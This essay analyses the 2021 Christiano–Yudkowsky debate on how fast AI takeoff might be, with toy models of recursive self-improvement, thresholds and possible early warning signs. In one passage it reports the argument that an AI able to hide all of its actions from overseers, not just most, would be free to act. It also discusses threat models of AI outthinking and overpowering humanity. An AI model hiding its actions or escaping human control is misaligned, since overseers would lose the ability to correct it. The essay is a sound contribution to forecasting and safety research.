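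### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up a result from a few days earlier. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. He wrote that this, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He compared EfficientZero with an earlier program, DeepMind's MuZero. The ordinary version of MuZero had needed 20 billion frames, and a more efficient version that replayed past frames had needed 200 million, though MuZero also reached higher scores.

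The log of the discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky shows that the size of the jump was hard to measure. Rohin Shah read the paper's headline figures as scores 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought scores meant little and wanted to know how many frames the older program would need to match the new one. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames.

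Christiano didn't think a fourfold gain was remarkable. He roughly estimated that the best methods on this test had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after, so EfficientZero's two doublings in one year followed three in the previous two. MuZero hadn't held the record when it came out, and in 2020 a small academic group did better with a program that was good at predicting what would happen next in a game. EfficientZero combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's way of searching ahead, and Christiano thought researchers in the area would have expected the combination to work. But he suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold, which would have surprised him at least somewhat.

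Christiano also said his opinion depended on whether DeepMind had already tried hard to learn Atari games from two hours of play, which he didn't know. If it had tried and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress. If it hadn't tried, the result was much less surprising. Richard Ngo objected that DeepMind regarded both Atari and learning from less data as steps towards general AI, so if it had neglected the combination, people weren't working on the path to general AI as thoroughly as Christiano's view requires. Christiano answered that DeepMind had published only two blog posts about Atari in four years, and that learning the games in two hours had almost no economic value.

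Yudkowsky again raised the worry that the decisive AI might come from a neglected part of the field. Christiano agreed that his forecast depends on this not happening, but he expected far more work to go into anything close to transformative AI than had gone into the language models of 2021.

Neither man had published odds on Atari before the result, so each could only argue about what the other should have expected. Christiano objected that an opponent can't gain much by pointing to single events to which Christiano would have given a 10% chance, because the opponent must also account for all the times when nothing jumped. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano gives each benchmark a 10% chance of a jump in a given year and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. A jump then favours Yudkowsky by two to one. A benchmark without a jump favours Christiano by only 90 to 80, but six of them cancel the jump.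 To know which view EfficientZero supports, someone would also have to count the benchmarks that didn't jump.

In October, Yudkowsky had posted a graph of AI results that he took as slight evidence for Christiano's view. He made the fair point that if EfficientZero didn't count because nobody makes money from Atari, most of the smooth results on that graph shouldn't count either. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance.

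A reader found a related loophole in how Christiano defines a field. Many people worked on Atari, but few worked on learning Atari from two hours of play, so one can call the field empty if progress jumped and crowded if it didn't. After a fast takeoff, a defender of gradual progress could say that AI in general was crowded but the technology behind the takeoff wasn't. Christiano answered that he would define the field by a task people care about, even one as broad as making money, and ask whether a neglected technology suddenly overtakes everything else at it. That closes the loophole if people agree on the task beforehand.

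In the exchange, Christiano described evidence that could appear before takeoff and would count against his view. He said he would be surprised if a clever idea from an uncrowded field led to a big application of AI, for instance if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be crucial to getting robots to work.

### How often trends break

Christiano defended trend extrapolation more broadly on its historical record, saying that it "works extraordinarily well relative to other kinds of forecasting". To guess whether an old prediction came true, he would first ask whether it extended a trend and how far ahead it was made. Yudkowsky had also seen the method work, and remembered people using graphs to predict the rise of solar power.

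Research on old technology forecasts mostly supports Christiano. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of such forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they had shorter horizons. However, events that experts had predicted were more likely to have happened at all, while quantitative methods were better at predicting timing. This gives some support to Yudkowsky, who claims to know what will happen with AI much better than when.

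Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran a stricter test in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They took the price histories of 62 technologies and, for a range of past dates, forecast later prices using only the earlier data. This stops a forecaster from choosing the curve after seeing the later prices. Simple rules did well, including one in which the price falls by a constant percentage every year. But a technology needs years of sales to have a price history, so the test covers what Christiano calls industries and leaves out most of what he calls innovations.

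In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts looked for breaks in trends and found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Large breaks do happen, but they are rare enough that a forecaster who predicts no large break in any given year will usually be right.

The group also found two precedents for growth that Christiano's takeoff test rules out. In one reconstruction of world output, two doublings around the time of the agricultural revolution came without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. Christiano had meant the test to rule out only growth more abrupt than any in history. He accepted that he had got this wrong, though he distrusted the ancient figures. He gave about a 30% chance that output would double in one year without first doubling over four years.

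The largest of the ten jumps was the atomic bomb, which increased explosive energy per unit weight by as much as about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the chats, saying that someone could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Energy per dollar is the right measure for a government planning a long war, but whether a single aeroplane can destroy a city depends on energy per unit weight. People who forecast takeoff have a similar choice between measuring what AI earns, which companies work hard to raise, and how fast AI could improve itself without those companies.

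## How to forecast AI from a model of its causes

No chart of AI companies' earnings shows how fast an AI could improve itself without help. Yudkowsky tries to work this out from an account of what makes minds powerful. He never listed the steps in 2021, but his reasoning resembles the reasoning behind the atomic bomb, which is easier to follow because physicists understand the mechanism:

1. Identify the mechanism. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons.
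2. Ask what it does when pushed far. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons.
3. Find the thresholds where its behaviour changes. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows if it causes more.
4. State what must hold at the end. A big enough lump of the right kind of uranium will explode.
5. Leave open what the mechanism doesn't fix. The physics doesn't determine which country builds the bomb, or when.

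In 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, reasoned roughly like this and correctly concluded that a bomb was feasible. They thought it would take about 600 grams of uranium-235, but a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms. Their conclusion still held because an aeroplane can carry 50 kilograms too. If the bomb had needed 50 tonnes, no aeroplane of the time could have carried it. Anyone who uses this method should ask how wrong the numbers could be before the endpoint changes.

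Yudkowsky treats general intelligence as the mechanism and predicts that it will lead to an AI that can outthink humanity and no longer needs its cooperation. He leaves open when this will happen and who will build the AI. In his logged discussion with Christiano, he described the decisive system as the first to keep getting better as people add computing power, the first to have the core of generality, the first to sustain its own improvement, or some combination of these.

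### The thresholds

If intelligence has a core of generality, a small change in design can make a system capable in many domains at once. Yudkowsky's evidence is that evolution added fairly few genes between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and people who build nuclear plants, and that it selected none of those genes for nuclear engineering.

He sketched how an AI might cross this threshold. Its builders combine perception, imagination, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills, then add reflection. Unlike a human brain, the resulting AI can grow a hundred times larger as soon as its builders add a hundred times as many chips, and it can run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster.

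Christiano argued in his essay that if generality is so useful, designers will accept high costs and slow speeds to get it early, so the first general AI will be weak. Yudkowsky found this very plausible, but he didn't see why a weak first version would stay weak for years once its builders gave it a hundred times more computing power.

Yudkowsky's threshold for self-improvement is easier to state exactly. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay from his 2008 debate with Hanson, he considered a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that computers can run. A compiler that makes programs faster can be used on itself, but it speeds itself up only once. He compared this to buying a single bond. By contrast, if an investor holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the investment grows by 4% a year for as long as the investor keeps reinvesting.

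Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to further improvements *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, an initial improvement of size 1 leads to a total improvement of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile relies on this mathematics, which is correct.

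However, people can use the same mathematics to see the threshold coming. As *r* approaches 1, the total rises steeply, and its inverse, 1 − *r*, falls towards zero. Enrico Fermi used this relationship in 1942 while his team was building the first nuclear pile in Chicago. He measured the neutrons as the pile grew, extended the line of the inverse to zero, and predicted almost exactly which layer of bricks would make the reaction sustain itself. Nobody has an equally good way to measure *r* for AI.

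Growth past the threshold can be fast or slow, depending partly on delays in the process. On its first run, Fermi's pile had a multiplication factor of about 1.0006, and its reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. It would have doubled in seconds or less if a small share of the neutrons hadn't emerged late. The equivalent delays in AI are the time it takes to run experiments, train new models and build chips. Yudkowsky expects software improvements, which would avoid the longest of these delays, to matter more and more as AI nears the threshold. In the September talk recorded by Christiano and colleagues, he said a chip industry that accepted AI's help at every stage would be a bigger part of takeoff than he usually imagined.

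AI also differs from a nuclear pile because people already keep its progress going. The threshold that matters for takeoff is therefore the point where AI working alone makes progress faster than people and AI together, which is much closer to Christiano's crossover. To get a takeoff of hours from the mathematics of chain reactions, Yudkowsky must also assume that an AI which can barely sustain its own improvement will very soon make progress far faster than its makers.

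Some abilities matter only when they are complete. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing will behave well because it would otherwise get caught, while one that can hide everything is free to act and might arrive only two hours later. He thought a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations had almost no economic value unless someone built a new city with fences around the roads. He also thought GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", whereas Christiano thought its main problem was that it was dumb.

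A rough calculation shows how much completeness can matter. If a task has 100 steps and one error ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Now suppose the error rate starts at 5% and halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% |
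| 1 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 73% |

The AI goes from useless to fairly dependable, but this still takes about four years. Yudkowsky is right that smooth progress in a technology can produce a sharp change in what it is good for. How quickly that change happens depends on how fast the underlying error rate falls, not on the threshold.

### Ninety-five per cent of the technology

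Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI would come first and transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepted the first claim but used these thresholds to attack the second. Before the Chicago pile could sustain a reaction, there was a pile that almost could, but it existed only an hour earlier and produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

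According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's argument depends on the belief that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. Yudkowsky thought this could fail in several ways. An AI with nineteen of twenty crucial insights might have much less than 95% of the intelligence. A little more intelligence might overcome an obstacle that had made all the earlier intelligence useless. And if the AI works on improving itself, a small initial advantage might grow into a huge one.

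He asked where he could find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. He also asked for a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

Amazon itself is a good answer to Yudkowsky's question about Amazon, since in early 2015 it was worth about a tenth of what it was worth when he asked. Bitcoin also had hardly any users and no established price for its first year or so. Both examples support his claim that the nearest rival may have almost no impact. But they also support Christiano's claim that a new technology starts small and takes years to grow, even when nobody else has anything like it. Yudkowsky can reply that a company has to win customers and build warehouses, while an AI might only need more chips. The argument then depends on how AI scales, and we can learn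 little about that from Amazon.

Yudkowsky said his scenarios were only counterexamples, showing that smooth progress in technology needn't lead to smooth progress in impact. They succeed at that, and Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of precursors alone. But to show that AI will actually jump, Yudkowsky needs his account of general intelligence to be right.

Christiano replied, as he had about the Wright Flyer, that innovations almost always start out weak. In a later conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra explained how this applies to AI. The first flight at Kitty Hawk suddenly changed how high a powered aeroplane could fly, which few people were trying to improve, but it didn't change the cost of travelling a mile, which large industries were trying to reduce. She said that on Christiano's view, the Kitty Hawk moment for transformative AI had already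 happened by 2021 and, like the original, hadn't been a big deal at first.

Yudkowsky objected to treating the Wright Flyer as part of any story about travel. He said, "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." He thinks general AI will also just happen one day, and that people will fit it into a grand trend afterwards.

Rob Bensinger, who edited the logs, raised a harder problem for Christiano by comparing two universes that differ only in whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person without much computing power. He saw no reason why ships or bridges should have improved more smoothly in one universe than in the other. If they would have improved equally smoothly in both, we can't use their history to tell which universe we live in.

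Carl Shulman, who mostly sided with Christiano, answered that history shows how much single ideas tend to contribute. Thousands of people have searched for ideas in computer science and engineering, and very few single ideas have turned out to be worth more than all the small ones together. A giant leap in algorithms just as AI was taking over AI research would, he argued, be an additional coincidence.

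Shulman's answer is persuasive about a typical invention, and it is a reason to doubt that the next good idea in AI will be decisive unless there is specific evidence that it will be. Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is such evidence, while Shulman thought brain size and stronger selection for communication and culture could explain much of it. The lengthening of METR's time horizons since then looks more like the slow start Cotra described, but Yudkowsky never ruled out weaker systems coming first.

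### What Yudkowsky ruled out and what he allowed

A forecaster who leaves the route open can still rule out some routes. Yudkowsky's statements in the 2021 chats add up to a fairly long list of things that he thought would, could or wouldn't happen before takeoff:

| His view in 2021 | Events before takeoff |
|---|---|
| Close to forbidden | World output doubles over a full four years |
| | AI brings in trillions of dollars and attracts trillions in investment |
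| | Somebody builds a factory that can copy itself, including its mines and chips |
| | An AI passes a strict Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a person |
| Allowed | OpenAI's coding tool Codex stagnates for five years |
| | Codex leaps ahead within two years and programmers everywhere adopt it |
| | AI adds enough to the economy for 10% growth in a year |
| | A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, long before growth takes off |
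| | The path to general AI runs through the part of the field where everyone is already investing |
| Leaned towards | AI passes through the human range faster with each new task |
| | AI needs a big new design, beyond larger versions of GPT-3, before it stops seeming not to understand what is going on |
| | The decisive AI is a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale |

He held some of these views more firmly than others. He called the absence of a four-year doubling "massively overdetermined", meaning he had several separate reasons to expect it. He first described AI revenues and investment in the trillions as "pretty darn prohibited", but a week later he said that even $10 trillion of spending wasn't absolutely ruled out, though it was much more typical of the kind of world Christiano expected.

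The predictions Yudkowsky was surest about depend heavily on his view that regulators would keep even very good AI out of most of the economy. In a world with open borders and fewer restrictions on housing and medicine, he found it very plausible that output would double before general AI had much effect, though maybe not within four years. If AI does transform the economy first, it will therefore show that he was wrong about bureaucracy, but it will be much weaker evidence against a core of generality, which could still appear later.

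Yudkowsky's expectation that AI will pass through the human range ever faster as it nears takeoff is closer to his views on intelligence. Chess programs took decades to go from strong amateur to world champion, and Go programs did it faster. But this is also a trend, and he worried that Christiano would simply extend it and make the same forecast. Christiano did expect such transitions to take years instead of decades from then on.

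Yudkowsky also thought that a trend in one technology will often fail. He expected that a test score researchers can aim for will often stay on trend but stop reflecting the ability people care about. He also expected a trend that spans several technologies to jump occasionally, when someone invents a design as important as the transformer, which is the basis of GPT-3. These expectations are sensible, but forecasters can't use them to predict which benchmark will jump next year.

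### Where the method comes from

Yudkowsky had been making this kind of argument since at least 22 June 2008, when he published *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. In MinibearRex's (2012) summary on the forum LessWrong, two things that look alike needn't work alike, and knowing about one helps with the other only if they are similar on a deep level. Yudkowsky mainly criticised people who built artificial neural networks and expected them to be intelligent because brains are made of neurons too. He compared this to building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would get up and walk.

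The general rule is sound, but later events have weakened the example. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which researchers built and trained without a theory of how they would produce intelligence. Yudkowsky was right that resembling the brain didn't guarantee that neural networks would work, but the resemblance was a better clue than he thought. Someone who used his essay to decide which research to take seriously would have overlooked them.

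Yudkowsky turned the rule into a method of forecasting during his debate with Hanson, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). One chapter, *The Weak Inside View*, distinguishes three kinds of problem. Engineers can plot a Moon rocket's course before anyone has launched one, because they can predict each part precisely. People who want to know how long a familiar kind of project will take should look at how long similar projects took, since they tend to be too optimistic when they plan out the details. When something is new and the underlying causes are changing, he thinks both approaches fail, and the best a forecaster can do is picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

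His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. He was willing to extend it from 2008 to 2015 but, as with Kurzweil's graph, not past the arrival of machines that outthink the engineers. He thought progress should then speed up, but he didn't claim to know by how much.

Faster designers are a good reason to expect the trend to change, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden change, because engineers were already using each generation of computers to design the next. Some of the feedback Yudkowsky described had therefore been part of the trend from the beginning.

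Hanson disputed the distinction between deep and surface features. *Abstraction, Not Analogy* gives the example of a hammer. Its colour and texture are surface features to someone who wants to know how hard it is to carry, but they are what matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Hanson thought the question was which abstraction is useful for which purpose. This is a fair correction, since calling a feature "deep" doesn't show that it controls the outcome. Yudkowsky's point about Moore's law still holds, because anyone forecasting chips designed by machines has reason to care how fast the designers think.

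Yudkowsky tried to make the argument more exact in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He began with two conflicting lessons. Psychologists had found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they remember last year than if they imagine the details. This favours using measurable curves over inventing hidden quantities. The economist Robert Lucas had shown why measured curves can fail. The Phillips curve held while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, but it shifted once the bank stopped and workers and employers came to expect rising prices. This favours looking for something deeper that stays the same when policy changes, or when minds become faster and larger.

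To forecast takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted to know the underlying return on thinking, meaning how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He couldn't measure this curve, so he used history to look for limits on its shape. This argument is more disciplined than a general appeal to deep causes because others can dispute each limit separately. But a limit derived from evolution only helps forecast AI if it also applies to machines, which people design and train in a different way.

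### Easy calls and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares explain the method to a general audience. They argue that some facts about the future are easy to predict and others nearly impossible, and that good forecasters can tell which are which. When the laws of physics allow a technology, it is often safe to predict that somebody will eventually build it. People used this reasoning to predict aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets to the Moon, even though sceptics pointed out that nobody had made one before. Predicting when a technology will arrive is much harder.

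Yudkowsky has long made a similar point about chess. A spectator who couldn't guess any of a champion's moves can still be sure the champion will beat a beginner.

These predictions are easy for different reasons. We know an ice cube will melt in a warm room because thermodynamics is among the best-tested theories in science, and it applies no matter how the molecules move. We know a champion will beat a beginner because people have played millions of games and recorded the results. This prediction requires those records but no theory of how champions think. On the Elo scale, a player who is 1,600 points ahead should lose only about one game in ten thousand.

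Physics alone supports a weaker kind of prediction, because it can show that a technology is possible but not that anyone will pay for it. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and rocket equations showed how much fuel a trip to the Moon would take. Permanent bases on the Moon also look physically possible, but nobody has built one. Successful predictions are easier to remember than failures, so a list of them makes this kind of reasoning look more reliable than it is.

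Human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible, and companies are spending enormous sums to build it. The prediction that someone will eventually build an AI smarter than people is therefore about as well founded as the prediction of flight was. If such an AI were far more capable than humanity and had goals incompatible with human survival, the comparison with chess would give some reason to expect it to win. But chess players start with equal forces and follow fixed rules, and we have no record of humanity competing against a greater intelligence.

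The claim that the AI would want such a thing has no comparable support. It depends on what training does to an AI's goals. Researchers have run many experiments and made serious arguments about this, but they have no theory as well tested as thermodynamics. Someone can find the danger very credible and still deny that it is as easy to predict as melting ice.

Fast takeoff is a separate claim about the route and its timing, including how long takeoff lasts and whether the economy changes first. By the standard in Yudkowsky and Soares's own book, these are hard to predict. An AI could take ten years to become far more capable than humanity and still reach the endpoint they fear. Yudkowsky's confidence that there would be no four-year doubling therefore needs its own justification, separate from his case for the endpoint.

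### How a causal forecast fails

A causal forecast about something that has never happened can be wrong for decades before anyone can prove it, whereas forecasters can usually check a trend forecast against new data within a year or two.

The physicist Lord Kelvin made such a mistake about the age of the Earth. In 1862 he calculated how long a molten ball of rock would take to cool to the Earth's present state, and got roughly 100 million years. By 1897 he had reduced this to between 20 and 40 million. Many geologists thought the Earth was older, judging by how slowly sediment builds up, but some cut their estimates to fit his physics. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

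Kelvin's equations for heat flow were correct, but he wrongly assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior as it does through a solid block. In 1895 his former assistant, John Perry, pointed out that the Earth could be far older than Kelvin had estimated if material deep inside it moved and carried heat towards the surface. Kelvin's estimate lasted so long partly because nobody could look inside the Earth, and partly because the steps in his argument that people could check were so good.

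Yudkowsky's forecast has a similar structure. The mathematics of self-sustaining growth is certain, but it doesn't determine how much a given improvement in AI helps produce the next one. Christiano's estimate of the takeoff's length doesn't determine this either.

Yudkowsky's ideas about intelligence are also hard to contradict because he can fit new results into them. In 2021 he explained GPT-3's wide range of skills by saying that its training method memorises enormous numbers of shallow patterns, and that the model still lacked a deeper kind of generality. This was a reasonable interpretation. He also expected that AI would need a big new design to go much further, which seems like a claim that events could refute.

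Christiano listed several possible changes to the transformer to find out which ones Yudkowsky would count as big. Yudkowsky said several were. Christiano said that by that standard the field was already making more than one big change a year, so another one wouldn't tell them much. Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to find a big change to try and much harder to find one that brings a big improvement.

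He could have described the missing design more precisely, but he didn't want to help anyone build it. If he is right about the danger, that is a good reason to withhold the details. But withholding them also means other people can't check the part of his model that the forecast depends on most.

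## What a model of the endpoint should say about the years before it

Yudkowsky wouldn't describe the missing design, so other people can test his model only through its consequences. In their September log, Christiano and colleagues argued about whether any of those consequences would show up early. Christiano wished Yudkowsky would turn his belief that AI is different into a prediction people could check before the end. Cotra thought a theory of intelligence good enough to forecast takeoff should at least imply something about what AI can't do before takeoff.

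Two people can agree about the near future and still disagree about what comes after it. Suppose they are watching a pan of water heat up on a stove. One extrapolates from the past thermometer readings, and the other knows that water boils at 100°C. Both will correctly predict 60°C, 70°C and 80°C, so the pan's temperature won't show which of them understands water until it stops rising. But the one who knows about boiling could demonstrate that the temperature levels off in under a minute, by heating a spoonful of water over a flame.

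Christiano said that he and Yudkowsky both expected AI to look like other technologies in the near term, and that each then followed the process to what he saw as its natural endpoint. Whether Yudkowsky can test his model on a small scale before takeoff depends on how the cause of takeoff changes in the years leading up to it.

### A multiplication factor that rises or jumps

A toy model illustrates how much depends on this. Suppose each unit of work on AI research, whether a person or an AI does it, improves AI enough for AI to contribute *k* further units. One unit of human work then yields 1/(1 − *k*) units in total, by the same arithmetic as in Yudkowsky's threshold for self-improvement.

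When *k* is 0.5, the total is 2, so AI doubles what people would achieve alone. That is Christiano's crossover point. AI research can keep itself going without people only when *k* reaches 1. Now let *k* rise by 0.1 a year from the crossover:

| Year | *k* | Eventual yield of one unit of human work | Pace of research if each round takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
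| 2 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | No limit | 13 |

The last column gives the pace of research as a multiple of what people would manage alone, allowing for the time AI takes to turn one improvement into the next. This delay lowers the figures, because the later rounds of improvement haven't happened yet. Even so, a year before the threshold, research is going at almost seven times the human-only pace, and anyone who measures it has had years of warning by then.

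If *k* instead jumps from 0.5 to 1.1 in one step, the pace stays at 2 until the day of the jump, so there is no warning. After the jump, research reaches about 28 times the human pace after a year if rounds last a month, and about 200 times within a month if they last a day. A takeoff of days therefore needs short rounds as well as a jump.

This also qualifies Yudkowsky's comparison between multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. In their first log, Yudkowsky and Christiano record him using it against the claim that mediocre self-improvement must come well before great self-improvement. He said there was a "very huge gap in output behavior" between the two numbers. There is, but only after a great many rounds:

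| Rounds | Total from one unit at 0.999 | Total from one unit at 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

A nuclear reaction can go through thousands of rounds in seconds. If an AI needs a day to improve itself once, 1,000 rounds take almost three years, and even then a system that started just above the threshold and one that started just below it differ by less than a factor of three. Crossing the threshold therefore matters immediately only if the rounds are very short or the step across it is large.

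### Phase changes in smooth systems

A reader of the logs complained that Christiano kept demanding continuous models and Yudkowsky kept demanding discrete events, as if one excluded the other. The reader pointed out that continuous systems have phase changes. For example, steady heat raises the temperature of water until it boils, then turns it into steam.

The reader proposed that the quality of AI, *a*, improves at the rate *h* + *ra*, where *h* is the contribution of people and *ra* is the contribution of AI itself. Progress follows a straight line at first, when *ra* is tiny, and becomes exponential, without any sudden jump, as *ra* grows far larger than *h*.

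Christiano answered that this was the right kind of model but didn't undermine his position. He had claimed only that AI takes over from people at about the speed they had been managing, which is true in the reader's model. Starting from nothing, AI takes (ln 2)/*r* to match the human contribution, and long afterwards its quality doubles every (ln 2)/*r*. If people took ten years to get AI to that point, the next doubling takes about six years, the one after it about seven, and later ones close to ten. The phase change is real but too slow to count as a fast takeoff.

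The reader admitted that the equation was nowhere near adequate, and Christiano found its form somewhat implausible. He expects AI to speed up its own improvement more strongly than the equation implies, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. But he draws the same conclusion about the handover, and that conclusion holds in any model where AI's own contribution grows smoothly from a small start.

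It fails if that contribution jumps. Christiano granted that AI could go quickly from much slower than people to much faster in some possible models, and said he had wanted Yudkowsky to supply one so that he could understand what Yudkowsky had in mind. In the log, Yudkowsky had offered mainly the precedent of human evolution and the analogy of the nuclear pile. The pile is a poor example for this purpose because Fermi predicted its threshold.

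### Why the factor might jump

Another reader compared Yudkowsky's idea of general AI to a steam locomotive with a missing part. Without the part, the engine produces no power, and people can only push it along at 1 km/h. Once they fit the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h without spending long at 20. In the toy model, *k* would be close to zero until the design was complete.

The obvious reply is that the first steam engines were weak, wasteful pumps, and engineers needed about a century to develop them into a working locomotive. Bensinger, answering as he thought Yudkowsky would, accepted that the first general AI would be pathetic compared with later ones. But he argued that its effect on the world would depend on facts about computer science, just as the effect of the first atomic bomb depended on facts about nuclear physics. This is correct, but it leaves open what those facts are.

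Unused hardware could also produce a jump. If companies already own far more computing power than a good design would need, they can run a huge number of copies of the first good design, or run it extremely fast, on the day somebody finds it. Its contribution would go from nothing to very large without a gradual rise.

Christiano's main reason for expecting no jump is that people look for profitable improvements and make each one as soon as it pays. Yudkowsky doubted that people are so prompt. The day before this part of the debate, markets were falling over trouble at Evergrande, a Chinese property developer he had been reading about for weeks. Traders had also been late to react to Covid. If traders can't smooth out the price of a share, which anyone can buy or sell, he saw no reason to expect investors to smooth out the arrival of AI.

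Jumps in markets are weak evidence about technology, because a share price can fall as fast as people change their minds, while a factory or a trained model takes months to build. Christiano noted that the market had opened 1.5% down after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks, and invited readers to draw whatever lesson they wanted.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, suggested Sputnik as a case where a threshold did produce a jump. A rocket that reaches orbital speed can deliver a payload to any distance, and governments badly wanted long-range rockets. Others replied that the rocket that launched Sputnik, when used as a missile, had only about twice the range of a wartime bomber.

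Shah agreed that a forecaster who knows of a threshold like this should predict a jump there. He thought such thresholds were rare and that AI didn't have one, and he suspected that this was the biggest difference between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Engineers also had plenty of warning of the orbital threshold, since they had calculated the required speed decades earlier and could measure how close their rockets came. Nobody has calculated an equivalent threshold for AI.

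### Evidence about how the factor moves

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research imply values of *k*. The forum essay that puts the speedup of overall progress at 1.15 to 1.2 times implies a *k* of about 0.13 to 0.17. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before implies a *k* of about 0.47 only if AI caused the whole acceleration. These figures are too far apart to tell how near the threshold is.

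The change from year to year would be more informative than any single estimate. Suppose careful measurements showed a speedup of 1.2 times one year and 1.5 times the next. *k* would have risen from 0.17 to 0.33, and at that pace it would reach 1 in four more years. A steady climb over several years would favour Christiano's view. It wouldn't exclude a later jump, but the jump would be smaller and people would already have had some warning.

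Christiano made such a forecast in the comments. He thought it possible that within five years somebody could use larger models and known techniques to build a system clearly on track to improve itself and eventually take off, though very slowly. It would propose changes to itself and judge them just well enough to move in the right direction, like a focused and conscientious but dumb child. He put the probability at perhaps 10%, and much higher if somebody made a serious effort. He believed Yudkowsky thought such a system unlikely without some missing ingredient. The system would have a *k* above zero but far below 1, which isn't possible under Yudkowsky's analogy of an incomplete locomotive.

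Yudkowsky also named some early signs. He expected better software to become more important relative to additional hardware as general AI approached. He was most confident that this would hold near the end, but thought it would also be visible earlier. He once guessed that doubling the hardware might bring general AI forward by only about three months. Christiano asked whether this was a claim about AI in general, and put the usual figure at about a year of software progress for each doubling of computing power. They had come close to a measurable disagreement, but neither of them pursued it.

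World output is a poor measure for detecting such signs, as Yudkowsky pointed out, because it adds up so many things that a jump in one of them hardly shows. In his example, computer production makes up 2.5% of the economy and then quadruples. Total output rises by less than a tenth, which could be mistaken for a couple of years of strong growth. Someone who wants an early warning should therefore measure the industry that supplies AI rather than the whole economy.

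Christiano also asked whether the graphs of model performance against size would look distinctive once AI hit the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether those graphs had jumped when researchers introduced the transformer, and Christiano said not really. Yudkowsky then said that the decisive technology might at first show no big jump on existing tasks and do much better only on tasks that few people were testing. This may be true, but it leaves an observer with very little to look for, because a smooth graph no longer counts against Yudkowsky's view and nobody knows which rarely tested tasks to watch.

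Yudkowsky relied most on evidence about brains, which people can study without waiting for AI. Cotra asked what he would conclude about takeoff if the difference between chimpanzees and people were mostly raw brain size. He answered that this would be a pretty different world, in which intelligence was less scary, because adding more of the same stuff would have brought predictably more of the same returns during evolution. On that account, *k* should rise steadily as AI systems grow.

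He didn't believe it. He argued that if bigger brains were enough, elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, should be very clever, and large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long ago. He concluded that our ancestors had better algorithms, which made additional brain tissue worth having. Christiano replied that elephants use much of their brains to run their big bodies. He noted that brain size had been growing ever faster in both primates and birds, so the change seemed to have begun long before the first humans. He guessed that a chimpanzee is about as intelligent as one would expect a person with a brain that small to be, after some allowance for culture.

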